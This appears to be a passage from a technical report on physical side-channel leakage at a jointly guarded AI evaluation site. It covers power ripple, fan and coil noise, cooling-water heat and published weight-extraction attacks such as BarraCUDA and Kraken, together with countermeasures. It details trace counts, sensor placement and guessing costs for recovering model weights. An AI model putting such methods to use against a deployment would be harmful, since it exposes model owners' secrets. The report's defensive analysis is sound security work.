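One of the two countermeasures Xiao and colleagues propose is to jam the signal with radio noise, much as the nearby Wi-Fi access point did by accident. The jammer would have to cover the whole 5 to 6 GHz range, which would disrupt Wi-Fi. A shared site can do without Wi-Fi, but jamming would also make it harder for inspectors to notice an unauthorized transmitter.

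The other countermeasure is to run dummy models on the same GPU. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated work alongside the model, and their accuracy fell below 50% once that work took up 45–50% of the GPU's capacity. Dummy work slows down the real work, which should matter less in an evaluation than in a commercial service. A more serious weakness is that averaging over thousands of passes will remove much of the dummy work's signal if it isn't synchronized with the model.

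Adding false structure should work better. Liang and colleagues suggest inserting many short layers that leave the model's results unchanged, and Maia and colleagues add steps whose results the model never uses. These additions appear in the same place on every pass, so averaging only makes them clearer. In Maia and colleagues' tests, the software labelled the extra steps correctly but could no longer work out the true structure. The model owner could add such steps before the evaluation, though the test owner would want proof that they don't change the model's answers.

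## What the building's power supply reveals

A host needs an antenna within a few metres of the machines to pick up their radio signals. Electricity is easier to measure, because all of it passes through equipment that the host owns and usually meters already. A meter on the main feed shows when the machines are working and may show what kind of work they are doing. Closer to the racks, a cheap voltage sensor can estimate how much power each server draws. Nobody appears to have recovered weights or questions from either measurement, but both would reveal details of an evaluation.

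### From the substation to the chip

*Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* (Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, 2023) describes how power usually reaches the servers in a US data center. Power from the grid passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps the machines running if the grid fails. It then goes at 480 volts to power distribution units (PDUs), each serving a group of racks. A transformer in the PDU lowers the voltage to 208 volts, and a strip of sockets in each rack feeds the servers. Each server's power supply converts the alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) for the voltage regulators.

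| Point on the path | Who can reach it | What a sensor there shows | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation or main feed | The host | The site's total load | About 10 |
| PDU, on the racks' side of its transformer | Depends on where the guarded area ends | The load of a group of racks, and ripple from each power supply | 200,000, which give one power estimate per server |
| A GPU's power cable | Neither side alone | Changes within the GPU's work | 200,000 to 10 million |
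| A GPU's built-in sensors | Software on the machine | One GPU's power and temperature | 1 to 10 |

The figure for the main feed comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which studies how an inspector could catch hidden training. A host could sample faster but might not gain much, because the equipment between the chips and the meter smooths out quick changes.

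Sensors next to the GPU show far more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes recording 17 AI models and 25 other workloads with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. Kimpson and colleagues report that readings from such a probe can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Joint custody keeps the host from fitting a probe alone, but the two sides might agree to install one to check that a machine is doing its declared work, a use described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Whoever reads that probe would get much finer data than the host's own meters provide.

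### Ripple from the servers' power supplies

The voltage of an AC supply rises and falls in a smooth wave, 50 or 60 times a second. International regulations require a server to draw current in the same shape. Its power supply does this with a power-factor correction circuit, which switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second. The current climbs slightly while the switch is on and drops while it is off, so the smooth wave acquires a fine sawtooth called ripple. Sen Gupta and colleagues approximate the current as

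i(t) = a₁(t)cos(2πf₀t) + a₂(t)cos(2πf₀t)cos(2πfₚt)

The first term delivers the power, at the grid's frequency f₀. The second, much smaller term is the ripple from switching at frequency fₚ. Multiplying the two cosines gives one frequency just above fₚ and one just below it, so each power supply produces two peaks 120 Hz apart on a 60 Hz grid. That spacing helps an observer tell which peaks form a pair.

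The ripple spreads to other sockets because the shared wiring has resistance. By Ohm's law, the voltage at the PDU is

V = V_UPS − R(i₁ + i₂ + …)

where R is the resistance of the line from the UPS and each i is one server's current. In principle, then, an observer could simply watch the voltage sag as the servers get busier. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, found that this works badly, because the UPS's own output wandered by as much as 5 volts while the servers moved the voltage by only a few thousandths of a volt. The ripple avoids this problem, since neither the grid nor the UPS produces much between 40,000 and 100,000 Hz. With 13 servers running, they tracked the combined power use of other customers on the same wiring with a correlation above 0.90 and a delay of about one second.

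Sen Gupta and colleagues estimated the power draw of individual servers, which is more useful to a host than the combined power it already meters. Even power supplies from the same batch switch at slightly different frequencies, because their components are never quite identical. The six Dell servers in the experiment switched at between 69,548 and 70,113 Hz, and the four Lenovo servers at between 65,314 and 67,549 Hz. A Dell server's frequency fell slightly as it drew more power, while a Lenovo server's ripple grew stronger. One voltage sensor on the shared PDU was enough to estimate the draw of all ten servers once a second. Over five days of varied work, the average error was below about 7% for each server.

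The method suits a host under joint custody, who cannot open the guarded racks. It was developed partly for operators of shared buildings, who cannot open their customers' racks either. It needs no test run on each server, because the software calibrates itself against the total power reading from an ordinary PDU meter. Sen Gupta and colleagues estimate that a finished sensor would cost about $20.

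An AI site would be harder to measure this way than those ten servers, which ran only CPU work. Large power supplies often contain two correction circuits that alternate, and Islam and Ren note that these produce lower, wider peaks, which would overlap more. The method also cannot separate machines that share a power supply. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, shared supplies feed the whole rack, so the ripple might reveal little beyond the rack's total power. The estimate could also be slow. When a Dell server jumped from idle to full power, the estimate took nearly 30 minutes to catch up, though the Lenovo estimate followed at once.

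Eight-GPU servers would make the host's task easier because fewer of them can share a circuit, leaving fewer peaks to tell apart. In Sen Gupta and colleagues' example, a phase, one of the three separate circuits in a large PDU, can feed up to 200 ordinary servers. The same circuit could feed only about five eight-GPU servers drawing 10 kilowatts each.

### Transformers and the move to direct current

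A transformer blocks most of the ripple, so a sensor at the substation would miss it. The three phases are also largely isolated from each other, so each needs its own sensor. The two sides could therefore keep the ripple from the host by guarding the PDUs as well as the racks. The host could then measure only slower changes in load. But some buildings deliver power to the racks at a voltage the servers can use directly, with no transformer nearby, so the ripple could travel further.

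The method also needs AC power all the way to the server, and Islam and Ren list DC distribution as a defence. Data centres are moving towards DC for other reasons, mainly to waste less power in conversion and to supply denser racks. *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) describes designs that take operators from AC to a hybrid system and then to 800-volt DC throughout. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA back a common 800-volt standard, according to *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers* (Patrizio, 2026).

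However, few sites will have made the change by the end of 2026. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026), says the 800-volt equipment is optional for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation and expects wider use with its successor, Rubin Ultra. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp*, says production will start in early 2027 and reports a forecast that large-scale deployment could slip beyond 2028. A shared site built in the next year or two would probably still use AC.

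Hybrid systems should already weaken the method. They convert AC to DC in a separate power rack, so the AC-side ripple would show only the combined load of everything that rack feeds. Converters in a DC system also switch rapidly and may produce their own ripple, but the equations above would not describe it.

### What the load shows about AI work

Even without the ripple, the host still sees the load rise and fall, which most easily shows when work starts and stops. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of servers with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in the US. An idle server drew about 420 watts, and one answering questions at full capacity drew 2,800 to 2,900. Fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further, took about three minutes to ramp up while the machines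 loaded the model and data. Question-answering jobs reached full power much faster. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a whole site's load can drop from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds when many of its GPUs go idle together. A host could therefore time an evaluation closely, including the breaks between rounds of tests.

**Training or inference.** During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second as the GPUs alternate between calculating together at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site's power use and wrote software to track this cycle even as it drifts. With five minutes of readings, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging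 over a full second smoothed out much of the rise and fall and cut the detection rate to 32%.

These results rest on simulated data. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings. They also warn that bulk evaluation can produce a regular pattern similar to that of training, because the machines repeat the same steps in unison. A shared test site runs bulk evaluations, so an inspector there might mistake a genuine evaluation for training.

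**Reading or writing.** A language model first reads the whole question and then writes its answer one token at a time. Reading keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy and takes 80–90% of its rated power, while writing spends more time waiting for memory and takes 40–60%, according to *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026). In one of the paper's recordings, which sampled GPU power every quarter of a second, an H100 server running a small Llama model received a question every four seconds on average. Power jumped when a question arrived, levelled off while the model wrote and dropped when it finished. Longer questions take longer to read and longer answers take longer to write, so someone could roughly estimate both lengths from a recording like this.

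A busy server's power draw is harder to interpret because the server works on many questions at once, reading some while it answers others. Its power rises with the number of questions in progress, up to a limit. When Vercellino and colleagues gave one server a whole batch of questions at the start, power rose with batch size until about 325 questions, then levelled off at 2,800 watts. Beyond that point, extra questions mainly made the run longer. Doubling the maximum answer length also roughly doubled the running time. The host could estimate the size of a small batch from the power and of a large one from the duration, but could easily confuse many short answers with fewer long ones.

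Load may also reveal something about the model's design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights, depending on the text. Wilkins and colleagues found that the power draw of two such models fluctuated even when the number of questions stayed the same. Power draw fluctuated much less in models that use all their weights for every token. A host might be able to use one server's power draw to tell which design a model has, although nobody seems to have tested this on a leading model.

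A host could practise on public recordings. NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* contains power readings from training and inference jobs, taken 5 or 10 times a second and labelled with each job's settings. The readings come from sensors inside the servers, so a host would still have to learn how its own wiring changes the signal.

If several jobs share a meter, software may be able to separate their power use. *WattScope*, by Guan, Bashir and colleagues, adapts a method that splits a building's electricity bill among its appliances, and uses it to divide the power of a server or rack among the programs running on it. The error was often below about 10%. The software has to know how many programs are running and of what kind, which a host might learn from the agreed test schedule. The tests used power readings reconstructed from five-minute records of ordinary cloud computing,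 where many programs repeat the same pattern every day. They did not include GPU work, and five-minute readings are far too infrequent to follow single questions.

### Model identification from the GPU's own sensors

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) have come closest to identifying a language model from power alone, but they used readings that a host outside the rack would not have. GPUs measure their own power and temperature, and software on the machine can usually read these figures, called telemetry, without special permission. The team recorded this telemetry seven times a second for two minutes while an NVIDIA A40 GPU ran one of eight public language models. A neural network trained on such recordings identified the model's family correctly 89% of the time on average, and 95% at best. Within a family, it always found the right number of layers or attention heads.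 Other programs running on the same GPU barely reduced its accuracy.

The task would be harder at a shared site than these scores suggest. The neural network was tested only on models included in its training, with just two or four candidates within a family. The largest model had around 3 billion parameters. A secret frontier model would be much larger and would not be among the training examples, so the host could at most say which known model it resembled.

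Chaudhuri and colleagues were worried about cloud customers who share one GPU, since each can read the power of the whole chip. NVIDIA replied that operators should switch telemetry off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and GPUs split between customers, and that it was considering how much more telemetry it could safely expose. At a shared site, the two sides might want to keep some telemetry, because it also helps with verification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses it to recognise training, based on about 1,400 runs across nine models of NVIDIA GPU. If the two sides did keep some, they would have to ensure that the readings leave the guarded area only if both agree.

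The host's meter could easily match seven readings a second, but it measures every GPU on the feed together, along with processors, fans and pumps. This mixing would matter less if the site ran one model on a few machines and everything else drew steady power. It is an open question whether anyone could then identify the model from outside.

### Averaging over many machines

As with radio signals, activity is easier to detect from the total load when the machines work in step. Suppose that 100 servers each vary by 500 watts as questions come and go. If they vary independently, the ups and downs partly cancel, and the total varies by √100 × 500 watts, or 5 kilowatts. That would make a single question that adds 500 watts to one server very hard to find. If all 100 work in step, the total swings by 100 × 500 watts, or 50 kilowatts. A synchronised training run should therefore stand out more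 on a large site, while single questions become harder to see.

Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site with 240 servers, each answering its own stream of questions. The typical variation in power, as a share of the average, fell from 58% for one server to 13% for the whole site. If the servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 4%. The rest probably comes from the daily rhythm that all the servers shared. The 15-minute readings showed little more than this daily rhythm.

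A shared test site would have less of this protection because it has no public users and may run only one model. If the test owner submits thousands of questions at once, the servers will start, fill up and finish at about the same time. Running unrelated jobs alongside the evaluation would help only partly. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, found that queued jobs even out total demand by filling idle capacity, but that quick changes caused by inference remain. Batteries could flatten these changes if they respond fast enough.

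Without such measures, the host would learn when each round of tests began and ended, and when many machines changed task together. It usually couldn't determine the timing or length of individual questions unless only a few servers were working. It would also learn the total energy used, because combining the machines' power draw preserves the total.

A host could estimate the model's size from its energy use. If the test owner is the host, it knows how long its questions are and may also see the answers. It could then divide the energy by the number of tokens and compare the result with models of known size on the same hardware. The estimate would be rough because energy per token also depends on the batch size and the software. The model owner could distort it further by running extra calculations. Kimpson and colleagues regard energy as only a weak limit on how much computing an uncooperative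 operator has done.

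## What sound, vibration and heat reveal

Nearly all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, and the fans and pumps that remove the heat make noise. A host could therefore follow the machines' load with a microphone or a thermometer, though more slowly and less accurately than with an electricity meter. Some electronic parts also make a faint, high-pitched sound that follows the computation much more closely, and in one experiment researchers used it to recover a laptop's encryption key. Nobody appears to have recovered a model's weights or a test question from sound or heat.

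### Fans, coils and pumps

A server's fans speed up when the parts inside it get hotter. Each blade pushes out a small pulse of air as it passes, which produces a tone at

f = (revolutions per minute ÷ 60) × number of blades

A seven-blade fan turning 4,000 times a minute hums at about 467 Hz. In *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues recorded Dell servers in a quiet laboratory and found tones between 400 and 500 Hz that shifted with the load. When the servers' power jumped from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about a minute to respond because the parts had to warm up. The sound energy was roughly proportional to the servers' wattage raised to the exponent 6.8, so a 10% rise in wattage nearly doubled it.

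Coils and capacitors in the voltage regulators make a different sound, often called coil whine. The regulators constantly adjust to the processor's changing demand for current, and the resulting changes in current and voltage make these parts vibrate. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, recorded such sounds at up to about 310,000 Hz, far above human hearing. Air quickly absorbs sound above a few hundred thousand hertz, which limits how much detail a microphone can pick up.

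Pumps make a deeper sound. QuakeLogic's *AI Data Centers & Low Frequency Noise*, a vendor's article, puts the hum of chiller pumps and cooling fans below 100 Hz and says it can pass through concrete walls. The sound of a fixed-speed pump reveals only that the pump is on. If the pump's speed depends on the coolant's temperature, the sound follows the hardware's load with a delay. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers face increasing infrasound complaints from neighboring communities* reports that residents near AI data centres have complained of a constant low hum, although some of it comes from gas turbines.

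| Source | Rough frequency | Delay behind the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Server fans | 200 to 4,000 Hz | Up to about a minute |
| Coils and capacitors | 10,000 to a few hundred thousand Hz | Milliseconds |
| Pumps | Mostly below 100 Hz | Probably a minute or more |

Low sounds pass through walls more easily than high ones, so pump noise is the hardest to contain, though it reveals the least. Coil noise, which reveals the most, is fairly easy to muffle.

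### Estimating load from fan noise

Islam and colleagues wanted to know whether a customer in a shared data centre could tell when its neighbours were using a lot of power, and so choose the best moment to overload the supply. They put four microphones on one rack in a university server room. A rack of 20 servers represented one neighbour, and two loudspeakers playing recorded fan noise represented two more.

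The room's air conditioning initially masked the sound of the servers, so raising the rack's load from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts barely changed the total sound energy. The air conditioner's large blowers turn more slowly than server fans, so most of their noise is at lower frequencies. After the researchers filtered out everything below 200 Hz, the sound energy at the higher load was about 1.7 times that at the lower load. Their laboratory measurements would predict a factor of about 11, so a lot of background noise remained.

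A microphone also picks up the nearest rack most strongly, so a loud reading could come from one busy neighbour close by or several further away. To separate them, Islam and colleagues modelled the recordings as

Y ≈ BZ + B₀

Y is the sound energy at each microphone in each ten-second interval, Z is the loudness of each group of servers over time, B is how strongly each group's sound reaches each microphone, and B₀ is the steady background. The observer knows only Y, so software guesses the rest and adjusts those guesses until the two sides of the equation nearly match. It allows no negative values because loudness cannot be negative. This technique, called non-negative matrix factorisation, needs no map of the room. The method groups servers whose noise rises and falls together, and the observer treats high combined loudness as a sign of high load.

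The method caught 54% of the moments when the load was high enough for an overload, and 48% of its alarms were correct. The load was that high only 6.7% of the time, so random alarms would have been correct at about that rate. The figures come from a simulated year, built by shuffling half-hour pieces of a single day's recordings. They do not show how well the method would work with new equipment or in a rearranged room. The useful range was a few metres, or perhaps ten.

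A microphone in a server room can pick up more than fan noise. In *AC/DCIM*, Wüstrich (2022) identified both device activity and error beeps in the mixed noise of a working data centre. A host might learn from the beeps that a machine had failed.

### Estimating load from warm air

A year before the acoustic study, two of the same researchers had studied temperature as a side channel. In *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, Islam, Ren and Wierman simulated the air flow in a data centre with 48 racks. Some of the hot air from a server drifts to nearby racks before the cooling system removes it. The simulated observer had six temperature sensors on its own racks and read them every ten seconds.

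Heat could take up to 100 seconds to reach a sensor, and a ten-second burst of 60 kilowatts, spread over 12 racks, warmed the air at nearby sensors by less than 1°C. An observer who waited for a high temperature caught 3.9% of the high-load moments. With a model of how air moved around the room, the observer caught 54%, and 53% of the alarms were correct. The software predicted each temperature from its current estimate of the neighbours' load, then used the difference between the prediction and the reading to correct the estimate. After a large, sudden jump in load, the estimate took up to 15 minutes to catch up.

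Many data centres now enclose the aisles between racks to keep hot and cold air apart. When Islam and colleagues cut the drifting heat by 90% to simulate this, the method became less accurate but still beat random guessing.

Both studies recovered load but no data, and the host can already read the total load from its electricity meter. Fan noise might help show which racks are busy, if the host can get a microphone close enough. Heat could matter more if the two sides use batteries to hide changes in load from the meter. A battery can supply the extra power for a burst of work, but the machines still give off the extra heat.

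### How a laptop's sound gave away its key

Genkin and colleagues recovered data as well as load from sound, extracting complete 4,096-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, from several models of laptop. One extraction in an ordinary office took about an hour. For some laptops, a mobile phone could record the sound well enough from 30 cm away, and a sensitive microphone could do so from about 1 metre, or 4 metres with a plastic dish to focus the sound.

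A laptop's processor performs billions of steps a second, too many for a microphone to follow individually, so the researchers made a single secret bit affect a long stretch of work. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. The researchers sent the laptop specially built encrypted emails, which its mail program decrypted automatically, and each email tested one bit of one prime. The software repeatedly multiplied by a long number with a regular pattern if the bit was 1, or by a random-looking number if it was 0.

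The software did this multiplication 2,048 times per email, so the difference in sound lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. In their FAQ, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) give an example in which the strongest tone was at 35,200 Hz for a 0 bit and 38,100 Hz for a 1 bit. They used each recovered bit to build the next email. They needed only the first 1,024 bits of the prime, because a known mathematical method can compute the rest.

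The attack worked because one small machine was running one task on inputs that the observer could choose and repeat, using software with public source code. That software also skipped some steps when a number contained long runs of zeros, which helped make a secret bit's value audible. A GPU running a language model normally performs the same steps whatever the numbers are, and a rack contains dozens of GPUs. A test owner that is also the host can choose and repeat questions, but it would still need to find inputs that turn one unknown weight into a lasting change in sound. Even at the laptop's rate of 1,024 bits an hour, extracting a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 900,000 years.

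A noisy room offers limited protection. Most of the useful sound is above 10,000 Hz, where fans make little noise, so Genkin and colleagues could filter the fans out. They say an observer can also tell several computers apart by their positions or distinctive sounds. Running other work on the laptop's spare processor cores helped the attack because it moved the useful sound to lower frequencies.

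### What a microphone can learn from a GPU

The experiment most similar to an AI site used a single gaming card. In *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) recorded the sound of an NVIDIA RTX 2060 Super while it ran one of ten well-known image-recognition networks. Their microphone sat in a 3D-printed dish and could record frequencies up to 80,000 Hz. They removed the computer's side panel and fixed the card's fan at 60% of full speed so that changes in fan noise would not affect the results.

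From 10 cm away, Arefin and Serwadda's software identified the network correctly 85.5% of the time at best, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 63.5% at 60 cm and 49% at 120 cm. When the networks were modified versions that were not in its training data, the software matched them to the right family at most 42% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Arefin and Serwadda recovered no weights or images. A secret model would be at least as unfamiliar to the software as those modified networks, and joint custody would usually keep the microphone more than 120 cm away.

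No acoustic attack on a GPU seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the 2026 study that recorded an NVIDIA H200, used a current probe rather than a microphone. It is therefore unknown how much the sound of a server GPU's coils reveals, or whether anyone could pick it out in a full rack.

### Cooling water as a signal

Liquid cooling removes much of the fan noise because water carries away most of the heat. Results from air-cooled server rooms are therefore a poor guide to modern AI racks. The coils still vibrate and may be easier to hear in a quieter room.

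The host gains a new signal in exchange. Its chilled water usually cools a separate loop of liquid that runs through the machines, and the two meet in a heat exchanger. The host needs to know the flow and temperature of its own water to run the chillers, and from these it can calculate the heat:

P = mc(T_return − T_supply)

P is the heat in kilowatts, m is the flow in kilograms a second, and c is 4.19 kilojoules, the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C. If 24 litres of water a second come back 10°C warmer, the machines are giving off about 1 megawatt.

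This signal is slow because the water takes time to warm up. Suppose that a loop holds 300 litres, that 3 litres flow through it each second, and that the water mixes perfectly. The machines' load then jumps by 60 kilowatts. If the load stayed there, the water would eventually run 60 ÷ (3 × 4.19) = 4.8°C warmer. After t seconds, the rise is

ΔT = 4.8 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here τ is the volume divided by the flow, or 100 seconds. A ten-second burst therefore warms the water by only 0.45°C, and the warmth then fades over several minutes. A second burst soon afterwards would blur into the first. Adding a 2,700-litre buffer tank raises τ to 1,000 seconds:

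| Length of the 60 kW burst | Rise with the 300-litre loop | Rise with the buffer tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.45°C | 0.05°C |
| 1 minute | 2.2°C | 0.28°C |
| 10 minutes | 4.8°C | 2.2°C |
| 1 hour | 4.8°C | 4.6°C |

The tank hides short bursts well, but a round of tests lasting an hour remains obvious. A host with a precise thermometer could also undo some of the smoothing, because the water in the smaller loop starts to warm at about 0.05°C a second as soon as the load rises. Chips, pipes and the heat exchanger also store heat, which would make the smoothing harder to undo. All the heat eventually reaches the host, so no tank can hide the total energy used.

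### Quieter machines and steadier heat

Running fans and pumps at a constant speed stops their noise from following the load. Islam and colleagues object that running fans at full speed wastes a lot of energy, and that the operator of a shared data centre does not control its customers' servers. These objections matter less at a jointly guarded site, where both sides agree on the settings and an evaluation lasts for a limited time. But steady fans also make coil noise easier to study, which is why Arefin and Serwadda fixed theirs. A fixed pump speed keeps the flow constant but does not remove the temperature signal.

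Sound-rated walls and sealed doors are a better defence against coil noise. Genkin and colleagues muffled their signal almost completely by placing a sheet of cork in front of the microphone. A metal vent designed to block radio waves let the sound through, but covering it with cardboard eliminated the signal. A room that blocks radio waves may therefore still leak sound, especially if it needs large air vents. Liquid cooling allows smaller vents, but the pipes need their own openings in any radio shield.

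Loudspeakers playing noise across the relevant frequencies could mask any sound that gets through the walls. The noise would be unpleasant in an office but is easier to accept in a machine room with few people in it. It has to include ultrasound, which ordinary loudspeakers reproduce poorly.

**Vibration mounts.** Pumps and fans also shake the floor and the pipes, where a host could attach a sensor outside the guarded area. Springs or rubber mounts reduce this if their natural frequency is well below the frequency at which the machine vibrates. In the ideal case, a pump vibrating at 50 Hz on a mount with a natural frequency of 5 Hz passes on about 1% of the force. Flexible sections in the pipes would help stop vibration from bypassing the mounts. Genkin and colleagues suspect that a laser could measure vibrations from a distance, but it needs a line of sight, so a room without windows should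 prevent this.

A buffer tank inside the guarded area smooths out short bursts of heat, and an electric heater in the same loop could smooth out longer ones. The heater would run whenever the machines were less busy, keeping the total heat constant. It could respond fairly slowly because the tank would cover the gaps, but hiding the load from the electricity meter as well would take much faster control. The heater would also use a lot of electricity. At a site with a constant heat output of 1 megawatt, it would use 12 megawatt-hours a day if the machines averaged half that load.

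## Whether leakage could reveal the model's weights

Nobody appears to have recovered a complete trained model from a GPU's emanations. Researchers have recovered individual weights, mostly from the first layers of small image models and with a probe right beside the chip. From a metre away, the best published attack could narrow down individual weights of a language model only on the assumption that the observer already knew the neighbouring weights. A host outside the guarded area therefore seems unable to steal a frontier model with known methods. A public model that its owner has lightly fine-tuned is more exposed.

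### Who knows enough to try

A test owner that is also the host is the greatest threat to the weights, because correlation analysis needs known inputs and the test owner knows them. This is an inference from attacks on single devices, since none of the experiments below took place at a shared site.

Knowing the questions may not be enough to recover the weights. A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called an embedding. This table is part of the weights, so anyone can download it for a public model but not for a secret one. Without it, the test owner would have to guess both the inputs and the weights in every multiplication, which the GPU attacks below do not involve.

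A neutral host could pass its recordings to the test owner, or keep them until the questions become public.

### BarraCUDA: a probe beside the chip

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. They removed the heatsinks and placed a probe between capacitors near the chip. They also ran the same model with weights they chose, to learn when each weight leaked.

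The GPU adds up its products one step at a time:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Here x is an input, w is a weight and s is the running total. If the observer knows the earlier total and the input, only wⱼ is unknown, and correlation analysis can find it. The observer can then calculate the next total and move on to the next weight.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
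| Layers attacked in the image model | First two | First |
| Traces needed per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line up the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The model uses all its weights on every run, so an observer can use one set of recordings to extract many weights. But the analysis takes six minutes per weight, so a million weights would keep one graphics card busy for 11 years, although the observer could split the work among many cards. Horvath and colleagues judged that a full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

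For a data-centre GPU, the researchers who reported the leak to NVIDIA suggest using several probes to cover all the processing blocks that the model keeps busy. Joint custody rules out even one probe. NVIDIA responded to their report by advising that physical access be prevented.

### Kraken: fewer traces near the chip

Kraken, published in March 2026 by largely the same team, attacked tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Language models rely on them heavily. The target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, running a two-layer image model. Horvath and colleagues placed a probe over the chip and recovered all 288 weights of the model's first layer.

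BarraCUDA had predicted the bit flips in one thread, a single stream of calculations. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and in this model each group multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at the same time. Kraken adds up the flips for all 16:

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

Each s is a running total before the instruction, s′ is the same total afterwards, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. This better prediction reduced the average to between 100,000 and 300,000 traces, even though the chip ran at 920 MHz, compared with 625 MHz in BarraCUDA.

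The image model also uses each weight at several moments in a run, as its filters slide across the picture. The team added the predictions for several of these moments and compared the total with the square of the summed readings. With three moments combined, the correct value for one example weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

The researchers made the weights easier to recover by setting three of the four inputs to zero, so that each result depended on one weight instead of four. Guessing all four together would mean trying about 4.3 billion combinations, and they expect it would also take more traces.

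### Kraken: a language model from a metre away

For the far-field experiment, the team ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. The antenna stood 100 cm from the chip, behind glass. The team targeted the first layer's query, key and value matrices, which the model uses to compute how the tokens in a text relate to each other.

The GPU adds eight products before it writes a result, so each result depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed that they knew seven and looked for the eighth. Weights in this layer fall within a limited range, which left 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the true weight ranked as follows, with 0 as the top rank:

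| Matrix | Rank of the true weight among 5,106 candidates |
|---|---|
| Query | 0 |
| Key | 4 |
| Value | 11 |

If the signal carried no information, the true weight would rank around 2,550 on average, so the leak looks real. But an observer who picked the top candidate each time would have been right only for the query matrix. There are only three examples, and Horvath and colleagues give no success rate for a larger sample.

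At one trace per pass, recording 2 million traces would take about 11 hours if the model writes 50 tokens a second. Distance makes this harder, and 1 million traces recorded from 25 cm without glass gave better results than 2 million recorded from 100 cm through glass. In open air, moving from one metre to five weakens the signal 25-fold, so an attack would need about 50 million traces, or 12 days of continuous recording. Walls and interference from other machines would increase the recording time further.

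Horvath and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that exploiting the far-field leak is "not yet practical".

### Why parallel work usually hides the weights

A distant antenna or a power meter records all of a GPU's simultaneous multiplications together. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how quickly this prevents an observer from recovering the weights. They built a small accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and recorded the whole chip's power use. Each multiplication unit multiplied the same input by a different 8-bit weight.

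About 20,000 traces were enough for the attack to succeed against one unit. With eight or more units in parallel, wrong guesses matched the readings better than right ones, even after 100,000 traces. In simulations without measurement noise, the attack failed at about 15 units, so longer recording probably would not help. Beyond that point, Brosch and colleagues say, an observer needs a local probe that picks up only a few units.

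That seems to contradict Kraken's far-field result, which came from a card with far more than 15 units. The likely explanation is that Kraken took advantage of units sharing a weight. Its leakage tests also filled each batch with 32 or 128 copies of the same input, so many units would have flipped the same bits at the same time. A real evaluation fills a batch with different questions, and the host's power meter would measure their combined power draw together with that of every other GPU on the feed.

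### The cost of guessing

An observer at a shared site would not start with seven of every eight weights. Guessing eight 16-bit weights together means 2¹²⁸ combinations, which no computer could try. Kraken offers a way to shrink the problem by splitting the result in two:

s = w₈x₈ + (w₁x₁ + … + w₇x₇)

If the first seven inputs stay fixed while x₈ changes, everything in brackets is a single unknown constant of at most 32 bits. The weight has 5,106 candidates, which adds about 12 bits, so finding each weight takes up to about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion) guesses.

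Suppose one AI chip could test a billion guesses a second, which is generous to the observer. BarraCUDA's analysis tested about 100 guesses a second on a gaming card, though it compared each guess with up to 20 million traces, while Kraken's far-field attack used 4,000 averaged traces.

| What the observer wants | Total guesses | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights of a secret model | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 560 million years |
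| Ten million adapter weights on a public model | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 5,600 years |

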